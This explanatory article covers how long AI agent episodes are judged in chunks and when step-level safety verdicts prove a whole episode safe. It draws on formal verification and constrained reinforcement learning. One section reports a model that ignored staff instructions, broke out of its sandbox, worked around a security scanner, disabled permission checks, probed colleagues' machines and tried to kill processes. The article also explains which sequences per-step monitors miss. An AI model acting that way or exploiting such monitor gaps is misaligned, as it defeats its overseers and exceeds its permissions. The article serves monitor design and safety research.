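# Judging long agent episodes in chunks, and the harms that only appear cumulatively

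## Long agent episodes and why they are judged in pieces

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, to work over many steps towards a goal that a person has set. One job can take hours and leave a record with more text than a shelf of books. Developers who want to know whether the agent behaved safely therefore tend to judge the record one action, or one stretch of actions, at a time. This is convenient, but an episode can be unsafe as a whole even when each piece is safe on its own. The programs that judge these records also make mistakes, and how many they make depends partly on how much they read at once.

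Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its billing program charges some customers the wrong amount, fix the fault, and email the accounts team a summary. The agent opens the bug report, searches the code, runs the tests, edits a file, runs the tests again, and after sixty such actions sends the email. Each action, together with the resulting observation (the text of a file, the result of a test), is a *step*. The complete run from instruction to email is an *episode*, or trajectory. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) trace the term "episode" to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. They distinguish an episode from a session, a continuous stretch of contact between user and agent, which may hold several episodes or only part of one.

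A *chunk* is a run of consecutive steps that a judge treats as a unit, such as steps 1 to 20 of the billing job, in which the agent looks for the fault. The judge is usually a *monitor*, a program that reads the agent's transcript and scores or flags it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor, and that it may read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. A flag can trigger an automatic safeguard or alert a person.

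A safety judgment on one step or chunk is a *local verdict*, and a judgment on the whole episode is a *global verdict*. *HINTBench* (2026), a test set for agents that go wrong without an attacker, uses both. It labels each episode as safe or unsafe, and separately lists the risky steps and the type of risk at each. The auditor works from the completed episode, so it can take step 47 into account when judging step 12. A monitor that runs alongside the agent can only use the steps taken so far.

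### Why not read everything at once

The most obvious obstacle is length. A language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). Chen and colleagues stress that the size of a model's window is separate from the number of steps in a task. The two need not match, because the software around an agent can summarise or discard earlier material and let the work continue. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined one such run, in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper from a research brief. Its main thread made 554 tool calls and handed work to 79 sub-agents. The software compacted its context eight times, replacing earlier material with a shorter version. The run came to almost 13 million tokens, 89% of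 them in the sub-agents' work. The agent never had the whole run in its window, and a monitor with a similar window would not either.

Even when a transcript fits in the model's context window, it is harder to judge if it is longer. In *Classifier context rot*, three leading models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when those actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

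Monitoring also takes more computation as episodes get longer, and for a monitor that works during the episode, the computation grows faster than the transcript. An episode of 500 steps at 1,000 tokens each produces a transcript of 500,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads from the beginning after every step reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 500,000. The total is about 125 million tokens, 250 times as many as reading the transcript once. Reusing stored computation for the unchanged part reduces this work. Even so, OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, even when detectors that need little compute run first and pass only suspicious cases to reviewers that need more.

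People cannot read all the transcripts instead, because, as Pilditch and colleagues point out, reviewers' time does not grow with the volume of transcripts. Asking a person to approve each action also stops working well after a while. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of permission prompts, and many stop paying close attention to what they approve. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer who started an agent at 10 p.m. and left it to work until 5 a.m., with nobody there to approve its actions.

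Long episodes are also judged in pieces because a verdict on the finished episode can support an investigation but comes too late to prevent harm. *StepSafe* (2026) separates three moments in an unsafe episode: the first action that reveals concrete intent or preparation, the action that crosses the safety boundary, and the first action that does the harm or makes it irreversible. Sometimes these moments coincide. When they don't, a useful verdict has to come before the harm, so the judge can see at most the episode so far. Anthropic's auto mode is an extreme case, checking risky actions one by one before they run.

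### Three kinds of harm

What a judge of pieces can miss depends on how the harm comes about.

A *single bad step* causes harm on its own. In the billing job, the agent might test its repair on the live customer database and overwrite real invoices. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another that attempted changes to a production database. A judge that examines the right step has a fair chance of catching such harm, though it may need information from outside that step. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier amounted to permission.

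*Budget-style harm* occurs when a quantity summed over the episode passes a limit, though no single step is large. Suppose the company allows the agent to look up at most 100 customer records for the job, and each query returns five. The twenty-first query looks exactly like the first but brings the total to 105, so the judge needs the running total or, equivalently, the *remaining budget*. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside agent episodes, in which harms to people and institutions build up over many uses of AI without any one event that makes the process visible.

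*Combination harm* arises from steps that are harmless separately but harmful together or in a certain order. Suppose that at step 12 the agent shares a folder with an outside supplier who needs a sample invoice, and at step 47 it saves a list of overcharged customers in the same folder. Sharing a folder that holds one sample is fine, and so is saving a working file, but the supplier can now read the customer list. If the episode is split after step 20, neither chunk contains both steps of the leak. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives a similar case, in which an agent reads an internal document that contains credentials and then sends an email. It also formally defines the general pattern as a sequence that violates a safety property even though every action in it passes the test "safe, given its immediate context".

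*SafetyDrift* concludes that monitors which evaluate each step independently cannot detect this. That is true of a judge with no memory, but the conclusion depends on what context the judge is given. A judge who knew at step 47 that the supplier could open the folder would call the save itself unsafe, and could then identify the harm from that single step. Information about earlier steps that a judge keeps and uses later is *carried state*. Budget-style harm requires the judge to carry only one number, and the order of the steps does not matter. Combination harm is harder to track because the judge must have kept the right fact out of hundreds before anything marked it as important. *TRACE* (2026), a method for compressing long transcripts into a form that a judge can use, is motivated by this difficulty, since the evidence may be sparse, arrive late, or mean something only when a reader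 puts it together.

Local verdicts *certify* an episode when "safe" on every piece guarantees that the whole episode is safe. For single bad steps, this guarantee holds almost by definition if the verdicts are correct. For the other two kinds of harm, it holds only under conditions on how the pieces share the total limit and on what passes from one piece to the next.

### Recall and false alarms

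A monitor's verdicts are sometimes wrong, and two rates measure how often. *Recall* is the share of harmful episodes that the monitor flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless episodes that it flags. Researchers also compute both rates for single steps and for chunks, so readers need to know which unit a figure counts to interpret it.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode are per action. The classifier has two stages. A quick filter, tuned to err towards blocking, checks each action, and a slower stage that reasons in writing rechecks whatever the filter blocked. On 10,000 real actions by the agents of Anthropic's own staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Adding the second stage also lowered recall. On 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed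 17%, a recall of 83% per action. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Converting such figures into rates per episode takes care. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and its errors were independent, an episode with 500 checked actions would have two false blocks on average and an 87% chance of at least one. Anthropic's design makes this tolerable because the agent can retry after a block. The system keeps a running count of blocks, and it stops the agent and turns to a person only after three in a row or twenty in total. Actual sessions can differ from this calculation because many routine actions skip the classifier and many sessions are short. Vorwerck reports that roughly 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a business-software company, contained a block, whether correct or not.

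Per-step recall is even harder to convert into per-episode recall. A monitor has several chances to catch an episode with several bad steps, but when the harm comes only from a combination of steps, no single step is bad. A monitor can therefore have perfect per-step recall and catch none of these episodes.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, gives a developer's own account of this gap. OpenAI had built an internal model to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, staff saw behaviour that none of their tests before deployment had shown. Earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, the sealed environment in which they worked, but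 this one often kept trying.

In one case the model was competing on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. Staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit to a public code repository, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its method. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other competitors had already seen the method and used it. In another case a security scanner blocked the model from reaching other systems' private solutions, and the model worked around the scanner.

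The model wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was getting past the scanner. This evidence was in the transcript, but the usual controls weren't designed to use it. OpenAI explains that many safety controls for AI assistants check one action at a time, blocking it if the rules forbid it and asking the user if it is sensitive. Each of the model's steps could pass such a check even though the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. OpenAI adds that a model that works long enough can learn what an approval system fails to notice.

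OpenAI paused access to the model, rebuilt the safeguards, and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models got worse at this as episodes got longer. The main addition was a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

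OpenAI tested the new system by replaying a small set of internal cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low in severity. In one miss, the model started a second coding agent with an unneeded setting that removes permission checks. In another, it explored other machines running under its owner's name and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to colleagues. In a third, it issued a command to kill every process it had the right to kill on a machine, and only a time-out prevented the command from running. The unneeded setting and the kill command were single steps that a check on individual actions might well have stopped, so that check still seems useful even when the whole trajectory is reviewed.

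The July report does not state how many cases OpenAI replayed, what share of the bad actions the monitor caught, or how often it raised false alarms, though OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and was still tuning it to interrupt less. The comparison with the old safeguards is also loose because, as a footnote acknowledges, a replayed model does not always attempt the same thing twice. The report is therefore good evidence that a monitor of trajectories can detect problems that approval of single actions misses, but weak evidence about how often it does. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised the company's candour but objected that the safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts without removing its motive to make them, and that the report does not explain why the earlier system detected the trouble only afterwards.

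OpenAI restored limited access and observed no serious circumvention in the following weeks. By August it was using detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and reviewers further up that examine the full sequence of actions. In September it extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all outside use of its GPT-6 Astra model that involves tools, according to the model's *Safety overview* (2026).

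## When safe chunks prove a safe episode

We assume for now that the monitor judges every chunk correctly. Real monitors make mistakes, but that is a separate problem from whether safe verdicts on all the chunks logically prove that the episode is safe.

An episode is a sequence of steps numbered 1 to *T*. Global safety is a function that takes the whole sequence and returns "safe" or "unsafe". A local judge does the same for a single step or chunk. A correct local judge returns "safe" if and only if that piece would be safe as a complete episode. A judge that flags everything never passes an unsafe episode, but it is useless. Certification is *exact* if the judge flags at least one piece of every unsafe episode and passes every piece of every safe one.

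*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) counts a trajectory as safe only if every segment of it is safe, where a segment can be any length from one step to the whole trajectory. Safe segments therefore prove a safe trajectory by definition, but only if every segment is checked. An episode of 500 steps has 125,250 segments. A developer who cuts it into 25 chunks of 20 steps and checks every segment inside each chunk covers 5,250 of them, or about 4%. The rest cross a boundary between chunks, so whether safe chunks prove a safe episode depends on which kinds of harm can occur only in a segment that crosses a boundary.

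### One bad step

In the simplest case, an episode is unsafe if and only if it contains a step from a set of bad steps, such as overwriting the live invoices in the billing job. The judge flags any chunk that contains such a step, so the episode is safe exactly when the judge flags no chunks. This holds for chunks of any length and steps in any order.

This relies on two assumptions. One is that later steps cannot undo the harm. If the agent deletes a file at step 10 and restores it at step 12, and the company considers the episode safe, a judge that sees only step 10 will raise a false alarm.

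The other assumption is that the judge can recognise a bad step from the step alone. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), treats access control as a standard case, in which a forbidden run is one that ends with an operation the program had no right to attempt. But the machine he specifies for this rule keeps a list of users, objects and rights, because users can grant and withdraw rights during the run. Suppose the company tells the agent at step 3 that it may edit the production database and at step 30 that it no longer may. An edit at step 47 is then a bad step, but the judge can't recognise it as one without information from step 30. A judge with no memory can check permissions only if they stay the same throughout the episode.

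### A pattern within a few consecutive steps

Suppose one restart of the billing server is harmless, but the database needs the next two steps to recover, and a second restart during those steps corrupts it. The harmful pattern spans at most three consecutive steps. If the agent restarts the server at steps 19 and 21, and the developer splits the episode after step 20, each chunk contains only one restart and looks harmless. Longer chunks make such a split less likely but cannot rule it out.

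Overlapping windows can prove that a harmful pattern of limited length did not occur. Let *k* be the greatest number of consecutive steps that the pattern can span. The judge reads steps 1 to *k*, then steps 2 to *k* + 1, and so on. Any *k* consecutive steps lie together in some window, so if every window is safe, the pattern did not occur. The certification is exact, but the judge reads almost every step *k* times. Longer chunks reduce the rereading, provided each one repeats the last *k* − 1 steps of the one before. For the server restarts, chunks of 20 steps with an overlap of two steps are enough and add only about 11% to the reading.

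Computer scientists call this kind of judge a scanner. *Sublinear-Time Language Recognition and Decision by One-Dimensional Cellular Automata* (Modanese, 2019) describes it as a machine without memory that applies the same test to every stretch of *k* symbols and accepts the input only if every stretch passes. Rules that a scanner can check are called strictly local.

Rogers and Pullum (2011), in *Aural Pattern Recognition Experiments and the Subregular Hierarchy*, give a test for whether a rule is strictly local. They were interested in which sound patterns animals can learn, but the mathematics applies to any sequence. For agents, the test uses two safe episodes that contain the same stretch of *k* − 1 steps, and splices them by following the first to the end of that stretch and then continuing with the rest of the second. If there is a *k* for which every such splice is safe, checking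 windows of *k* steps is enough to tell exactly which episodes are safe. If there is no such *k*, no window length is enough.

The server restarts pass this test with *k* = 3. The shared stretch is two steps long, so any three consecutive steps of the spliced episode also occur together in one of the originals. For other harms, a splice can join the first half of a harmful combination to the second half, no matter how long the shared stretch is.

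### A sum over a limit

Suppose the agent is allowed to refund at most $500 in total during the billing job, and a monitor flags any single refund over $50. The agent makes twenty refunds of $40. Each one passes, but they total $800.

Checking larger pieces against the full limit does not help. If the monitor splits the refunds into four chunks of five and checks each against $500, every chunk totals $200 and passes. Each verdict is correct, since an episode with only those five refunds would be safe.

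Widening the window does not help either. In one safe episode, the agent makes ten refunds of $40 and then does a long stretch of routine work. In another, it does the same routine work first and then makes its ten refunds. Splicing the two so that they share the routine work gives an episode with twenty refunds totaling $800. The routine stretch can be longer than any window the developer chooses, so no window would contain refunds from both batches.

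If the fixed limits on each chunk add up to no more than the global limit, an episode that passes every check is sure to stay within the global limit. If they add up to more, an episode can pass every check and still break the global limit by spending the full allowance in each chunk. With a global limit of $500, a limit of $50 per refund therefore proves an episode safe only up to ten refunds. For any fixed chunk length and any fixed allowance above zero, a long enough episode has enough chunks for their allowances to exceed the global limit.

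A $25 cap on each refund keeps an episode of twenty refunds within a $500 limit, because 20 × $25 = $500. But it also forbids a harmless $40 refund in an episode with no others. A $125 allowance for each chunk of five refunds is less restrictive, since it lets the agent refund $40 three times in a row. It still forbids four such refunds in one chunk, even if the agent makes none in the other three chunks.

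No other way of dividing the money in advance avoids this problem. Suppose there are at least two chunks, each long enough to hold $500 of refunds. An episode that spends the whole $500 in a single chunk is safe, whichever chunk it is, so an exact judge must allow $500 in every chunk. The allowances then add up to at least $1,000. Schneider points out that, in general, a monitor enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, but may forbid runs that the looser policy permits. The extreme case is a policy that permits no runs at all. In practice, a low cap prevents the agent from doing some useful work.

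Certification becomes exact when the judge carries the running total from one chunk to the next, because it can then pass a refund only if it fits within the remaining budget. The single refund of $40 passes. In the episode with twenty refunds, the first twelve bring the total to $480, and the judge flags the thirteenth.

The judge needs at least this much information. Another $200 refund is safe if the agent has already refunded $300 but unsafe if it has refunded $340, so the judge must be able to tell these two histories apart. The same argument applies to any two different totals up to $500. There are 501 such totals in whole dollars, and the judge must also be able to record that the agent has gone over the limit. These 502 possibilities fit in nine bits, however long the episode is. Schneider gives an example of a rule that needs ever more storage, in which a variable must always equal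 the sum of all its earlier values. A spending limit needs only a fixed amount because the exact total stops mattering once it is over the limit.

### Two steps any distance apart

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. Let *R* be a chunk in which the agent reads a confidential file, and let *S* be a chunk in which it sends an email. The rest of the work in both chunks is routine. Under this rule, the episode *S*, *R* is safe, but *R*, *S* is unsafe.

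A judge that carries no state between chunks bases its verdict on the current chunk alone, so *R* and *S* each get the same verdict in both episodes. If the judge passes both chunks, it passes the unsafe episode, and if it flags either, it flags the safe one. It can therefore certify an episode as safe only by forbidding harmless episodes, for example by flagging every email. Longer chunks don't solve this, because the two steps can always be more than one chunk apart.

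Telling the judge where each chunk comes in the episode does not solve the problem. Let *N* be a chunk of purely routine work. The episodes *R*, *N* and *N*, *S* are both safe, so an exact judge must pass *R* in first place and *S* in second. It then passes *R*, *S*, which is unsafe. This version of the argument also covers pairs of steps whose order does not matter, such as sharing a folder with a supplier and saving the list of overcharged customers in it.

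Rogers and Pullum show that even pooling the results of all the windows may not be enough. Their example is a rule that at least one B must come before any C, which has the same form as requiring an agent to get approval before it makes a payment. A safe episode might have *k* routine steps, an approval, *k* more routine steps, a payment, and *k* final routine steps. Swapping the approval and the payment makes it unsafe. No window of *k* steps can contain both, and each possible window occurs equally often in the two episodes, so a complete tally of windows can't distinguish them. An ordered list of what happened in each chunk would, but a judge that uses such a list is carrying state.

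The same authors show that a scanner cannot check whether a required step happened. Suppose the agent must back up the database, and does so in the middle of a long run of routine steps. Removing the backup leaves an episode whose windows all occurred in the original, so a scanner that passes the original also passes the episode without the backup. A tally would be enough here, because it would show that no backup took place.

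Linguists and computer scientists distinguish strictly local rules from strictly piecewise rules. As *Learning with Partially Ordered Representations* (2019) explains, a strictly local rule forbids certain substrings, whose symbols are next to each other, while a strictly piecewise rule forbids certain subsequences, whose symbols may have anything in between. "No email after reading the file" is a piecewise rule, because any number of steps can separate the reading from the email.

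*SafetyDrift* reports results that fit this argument. It compared monitors on 72 episodes, of which 38 were harmful. A language-model judge that saw one action at a time flagged 20 of the harmful episodes and 13 of the 34 harmless ones. When it saw the three most recent actions, it flagged 22 harmful episodes and 16 harmless ones. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the argument doesn't account for judges' errors, so the comparison is only weak evidence that a short window adds little.

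### Carrying enough state

The general fix is to carry enough state that the judge can decide on each new step using only the state and that step. The judge then updates the state and can discard the step.

For the rule against sending after reading, the state has two values. Schneider draws it as a machine that starts in "no file read", where every step is permitted, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. After that, it halts the program if the program tries to send, and permits everything else. Several such machines, one for each rule, can run side by side and together enforce all the rules, as long as each can halt the program. So one judge could keep both a running total for refunds and a marker for confidential files.

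The argument that this works comes from program verification. Lamport and Schneider, in *The "Hoare Logic" of CSP, and All That* (1984), describe how to prove that a program never enters an unacceptable state. The proof needs a statement about the program's state, known as an *inductive invariant*, that meets three conditions:

1. The statement is true at the start.
2. If it is true before a step, it is true after that step.
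3. Whenever it is true, the state is acceptable.

For the refunds, the statement is "the total is between $0 and $500". It is true at the start, when the total is $0. If it is true before a refund, and the judge passes only refunds that fit within the remaining budget, it is still true afterwards. The third condition holds because the company requires a total of at most $500. By induction, the total stays within the limit in an episode of any length.

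Lamport and Schneider value the method because it lets one consider each action in isolation and ignore the history, which a local judge needs to be able to do. But it works only if the state contains everything relevant, which they point out includes the program's current position in its instructions as well as the values of its variables.

The safety requirement is often too weak to serve as the invariant by itself. "No confidential text has left the company" is still true just after the agent has read the file, so a judge given only this requirement cannot determine whether the next email is safe. The invariant must also include the condition that if the agent has read a confidential file, the marker is set. The judge can then use the marker to stop the email.

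The judge doesn't always have to store the state itself. Lamport and Schneider regard it as a matter of taste whether a proof refers to the program's real state or adds extra variables to record the same facts, but for a monitor the choice has practical consequences. The payment system may already hold the total refunded, and the folder's settings show that the supplier has access. A judge that looks these up when needed can't lose them. But information the agent has read stays in the agent's context, so the judge has to keep its own record unless some system logs the reading.

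Judging agents that share a limit takes more care. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, analysed a problem much like the refund one. One process puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* of them, while another takes messages out. Lamport proved that the number in the buffer always stays between 0 and *b*. The proof had to show that each process kept to its own conditions and also that neither process could make the other's conditions false.

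Suppose two sub-agents share the $500 refund budget and have spent $460. Each checks the total, finds $40 left, and refunds $40, so the real total is $540. If each then adds its own refund to the $460 it read earlier, the record shows $500. Lamport and Schneider give the same example with two processes that each add 1 to a number. If reading and writing are separate actions, the number may go up by only 1. To prevent this, the system must check the budget and record the refund as one indivisible action.

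Sometimes nobody can write down what the state should contain, so Low and Kumar trained a neural network to learn it from trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. At each step the network updates a summary of the history, then estimates safety from the summary, the current situation and the action. The agent can also use the summary to choose its actions, and in their experiments an agent without it could not fully comply with the constraint. But a learned summary offers no guarantee like the one for refunds, because the network may have dropped a fact that a later step depends on.

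### Bad prefixes

Every violation of a refund limit or a rule against sending after reading happens at a definite moment, which makes it possible to judge step by step. Lamport's 1977 paper introduced the terms for this. A *safety property* requires that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* requires that something must happen.

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) precisely defined a safety property as one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which any continuation still violates it. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call this beginning a *bad prefix*. The first thirteen refunds of $40 form a bad prefix for the $500 limit, and an episode up to and including the forbidden email is a bad prefix for the rule against sending it.

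Whether a bad prefix exists can depend on how the developer words the rule. Suppose the agent can reverse refunds. If the rule is that total refunds must never exceed $500, a total of $520 at step 30 is a violation. If the rule limits only the net total at the end of the job, the agent could still reverse some refunds, so the judge can't yet call the episode unsafe at step 30. A developer who wants the judge to stop the agent in time needs the first wording.

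Duties to act raise a similar difficulty. If the agent must eventually email its summary to the accounts team, no unfinished episode has yet broken this duty, because the agent can still send the email later. The judge can find the omission only when the episode ends. A deadline, such as "within 100 steps", turns the duty into a safety property.

Schneider proved that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before a violation can enforce only safety properties. It cannot enforce all of them. For example, it can enforce a limit on the number of steps but not a limit in seconds, because halting the program does not stop the clock.

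Kupferman and Vardi show how to build a machine that recognises the bad prefixes of a given rule. Checking a system then means showing that it never brings the machine into an alarm state, which again requires finding an invariant. However, the machine's size can grow exponentially, or even doubly exponentially, with the length of the rule, depending on the language the rule is written in. A short rule may therefore require a lot of carried state.

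For most natural rules, they found a machine that needs fewer computing resources and still catches every violation, though it may miss the earliest bad prefix. That would suit an investigator who reads finished transcripts, but a monitor that has to prevent harm could raise the alarm too late if it relied on this machine.

Some harms do not fit the set-up because they do not depend only on the steps that took place. Suppose the agent reads an employee's salary and then writes an email about staffing. Whether the email gives away information about the salary depends on what the agent would have written if the salary had been different, so judging it requires knowing about episodes that never happened. Schneider concludes that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly the rule that information must not flow from one place to another, and that monitors meant to enforce it enforce a stricter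 rule instead.

The ban on sending after reading can serve as such a substitute. It prevents the leak, but it also forbids emails that have nothing to do with the file. The guarantee holds only if the developer has identified every way to read a file and every way to send a message. Schneider warns that some may be buried deep in the system. An agent can also send a document by saving it in a shared folder.

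The table lists what certifies an episode against each kind of harm, assuming correct verdicts and harm that later steps cannot undo.

| Kind of harm | What certifies the episode | What the judge must remember |
|---|---|---|
| One bad step | Verdicts on single steps or on chunks of any length | Nothing, if permissions stay the same |
| A pattern within *k* consecutive steps | Windows of *k* steps that advance one step at a time, or longer chunks that overlap by *k* − 1 steps | The last *k* − 1 steps |
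| A sum over a limit | Fixed chunk limits that add up to no more than the total, though these forbid some harmless episodes | Nothing |
| A sum over a limit, with no harmless episode forbidden | A check of each step against the remaining budget | One number |
| Two steps any distance apart | A check of each step against a record of earlier steps | Whether the other step has happened, and any details that make the pair harmful |
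| A required step that never happens | A check at the deadline or at the end of the episode | Whether the step has happened |

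## Splitting a total safety limit across steps

A judge that tracks the remaining budget can enforce a spending limit exactly, as in the $500 refund example. Reinforcement learning researchers work on a harder version of this problem, in which an agent must learn to do its job well while staying within a limit, even though the same action can have different results in different episodes. Because results vary, "within the limit" can mean several things, some of which are much harder to split across steps than others.

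The usual model is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a safety cost at each step and a limit on the total cost. The agent then looks for the best policy that stays within the limit.

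Suppose a robot has to cross a yard full of obstacles. It gets more reward the sooner it arrives, each obstacle it drives over adds a cost of 1, and the limit is 5. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven ways of writing such a limit, most of them variants of the four in the table. Here *c*(*t*) is the cost of step *t*, *T* is the number of steps and *d* is the limit.

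| Constraint | What the policy must ensure |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | The average of *c*(1) + … + *c*(*T*) over many episodes is at most *d* |
| Total cost with certainty | *c*(1) + … + *c*(*T*) is at most *d* with probability 1 |
| Cost per step | *c*(*t*) is at most a limit for step *t*, at every step |
| Probability of ever being unsafe | The chance of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode is at most δ |

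A limit on expected total cost is one of the most popular forms, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. It is also lenient, because it restricts only the average. If the limit is 5 obstacles per trip, a robot that drives over none on nine trips out of ten and 50 on the tenth complies. If the limit must hold with certainty, any chance of a trip with six obstacles makes the policy unsafe. Wachi and colleagues note that requiring certainty usually increases safety but reduces reward.

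Many papers also discount costs, so that later costs count for less. This keeps the total finite when an episode has no fixed end, but it works poorly for long agent episodes. With a discount of 1% per step, a harm at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as the same harm at the start.

### The remaining budget

Let *b*(*t*) be the budget that remains just before step *t*. With no discounting, it starts at the limit and falls by the cost of each step:

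*b*(1) = *d*, and *b*(*t* + 1) = *b*(*t*) − *c*(*t*).

If no cost is negative, these two statements are equivalent:

- The total *c*(1) + … + *c*(*T*) is at most *d*.
- At every step *t* from 1 to *T*, the cost *c*(*t*) is at most *b*(*t*).

This holds because *b*(*t*) is the limit *d* minus the total cost of the steps before *t*, so a cost that fits within *b*(*t*) keeps the running total through step *t* at or below *d*. If every step's cost fits, the running total at step *T*, which is the full total, is also at most *d*. Conversely, if the full total is at most *d*, so is every earlier running total, because non-negative costs never lower the total.

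With a limit of 5 and costs of 2, 0, 1 and 2, the budgets before the four steps are 5, 3, 3 and 2. Every cost fits within its budget, and the total is 5. If the last step cost 3 instead, it would exceed the remaining 2, and the total would be 6.

The equivalence holds only if the sum includes the current step. Wachi and colleagues include it in their proof, but the sum printed in the statement of their first lemma stops one step early, which would make the claim false. For example, if the limit is 5 and the first step adds 6, that step breaks the limit, but the printed sum is still zero because it leaves that step out.

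It also needs costs that are never negative. Suppose the robot repairs some of the damage it has done, and the repair counts as a cost of −3. Costs of 4, 3 and −3 add up to 4, which is within the limit, but the second step costs 3 when only 1 remains. Passing every step still proves that the total is within the limit, since the check at the last step covers the whole sum. But a judge using the check will flag some episodes that end within the limit, because it enforces the stricter rule that the running total must never exceed *d*. The refund limit example had the same difference between a cap that applies throughout the job and a cap on the net total at the end.

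The equivalence holds in each individual episode, so it also applies to limits that must hold with certainty. A policy is certain to keep the total within *d* if and only if it is certain to keep each cost within the budget remaining at the time. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) argue that the step-by-step form is easier to work with because the agent knows the current threshold when it acts, whereas estimating a total requires predicting the agent's whole path.

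They also warn that an agent can pass every check and still get stuck. If 0.1 of the budget remains and every available action would use 0.5, the agent has no safe choice left. A judge of finished episodes can ignore this problem because it will flag the next step, but an agent that has to act needs to look further ahead than the current budget.

Their algorithm deals with dead ends by assuming that the agent can always make an emergency stop and return to the start. At each step it works out which actions are very likely to stay within the budget, allowing for its uncertainty about how much of it each action would use. If there are none, it stops and penalises the action that led there, so that the agent learns to avoid the situation. They consider this assumption natural when safety is critical, but acknowledge that stopping can be expensive if a person has to help. For a software agent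 halfway through moving a database, stopping could itself do damage.

### Adding the budget to the agent's state

A policy that depends only on the robot's position can't make good use of a budget, because it chooses actions the same way however much of the budget is left. The robot should be able to take a shortcut over two obstacles when it has 5 left and refuse it when it has 1 left.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, solve this by adding the remaining budget to the state. The method changes the environment in three ways:

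1. The state becomes a pair, such as the robot's position and its remaining budget. The budget starts at the limit.
2. After each action, the environment subtracts the cost of that action from the budget.
3. As long as the budget is zero or more, the agent receives its usual rewards. Once the budget is negative, it receives a large penalty at every step instead.

This removes the separate constraint, so any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can search for the best policy. With discounting, the environment also has to divide the remaining budget by the discount factor after each step, because later costs count for less.

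In the ideal version, the penalty for overspending is infinite. Sootla and colleagues show that, when nothing in the environment is random, the modified problem then has the same optimal policies as the constrained one. For random environments, they prove two results under mild conditions. First, with any finite penalty, some optimal policy depends only on the original state and the budget, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything else about the past. Second, as the penalty grows, the optimal value approaches the optimal value under an infinite penalty. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so an agent may still risk overspending if it stands to gain enough.

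The budget is part of the state, so a developer can change the limit by changing the starting value. Sootla and colleagues found that a policy trained with one budget could generalise to others, and that an agent could learn to handle a range of budgets by training with random starting values. Low and Kumar's network had to learn from labelled trajectories what to remember, but here the developer already knows that the total is what matters and can supply it directly.

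The method penalizes the agent only after it exceeds the limit, so the agent may do so many times while it learns. Wachi and colleagues' survey therefore lists the method as guaranteeing safety once training converges, but not during training.

### Why a limit on average cost is harder to split

A similar equivalence holds for expected total cost. If no cost is negative, the expected total is at most *d* if and only if the expected cost at every step is at most the expected remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues prove this by applying the earlier result to expected values.

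But the average remaining budget depends on what the policy did before. Suppose one policy incurs an average cost of 1 at the first step and another incurs 4. With a total limit of 5, the first policy has an average of 4 left for the second step and the other has 1, so an average cost of 3 at the second step is acceptable only for the first policy. A developer therefore can't set the local threshold in advance, because it changes whenever training changes the policy.

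A judge also cannot check such a threshold on a single episode. The robot that drives over 50 obstacles on one trip in ten complies on average, but a judge who sees only the bad trip cannot tell how the other nine went. Checking each episode against its own remaining budget would keep the average within the limit, but it would also rule out the robot's policy, which the expected-cost constraint allows.

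A developer can also set a fixed limit on the average cost of each step, with the limits adding up to at most *d*. As with the refunds, this is safe but can rule out policies that comply with the overall limit.

### Lyapunov functions

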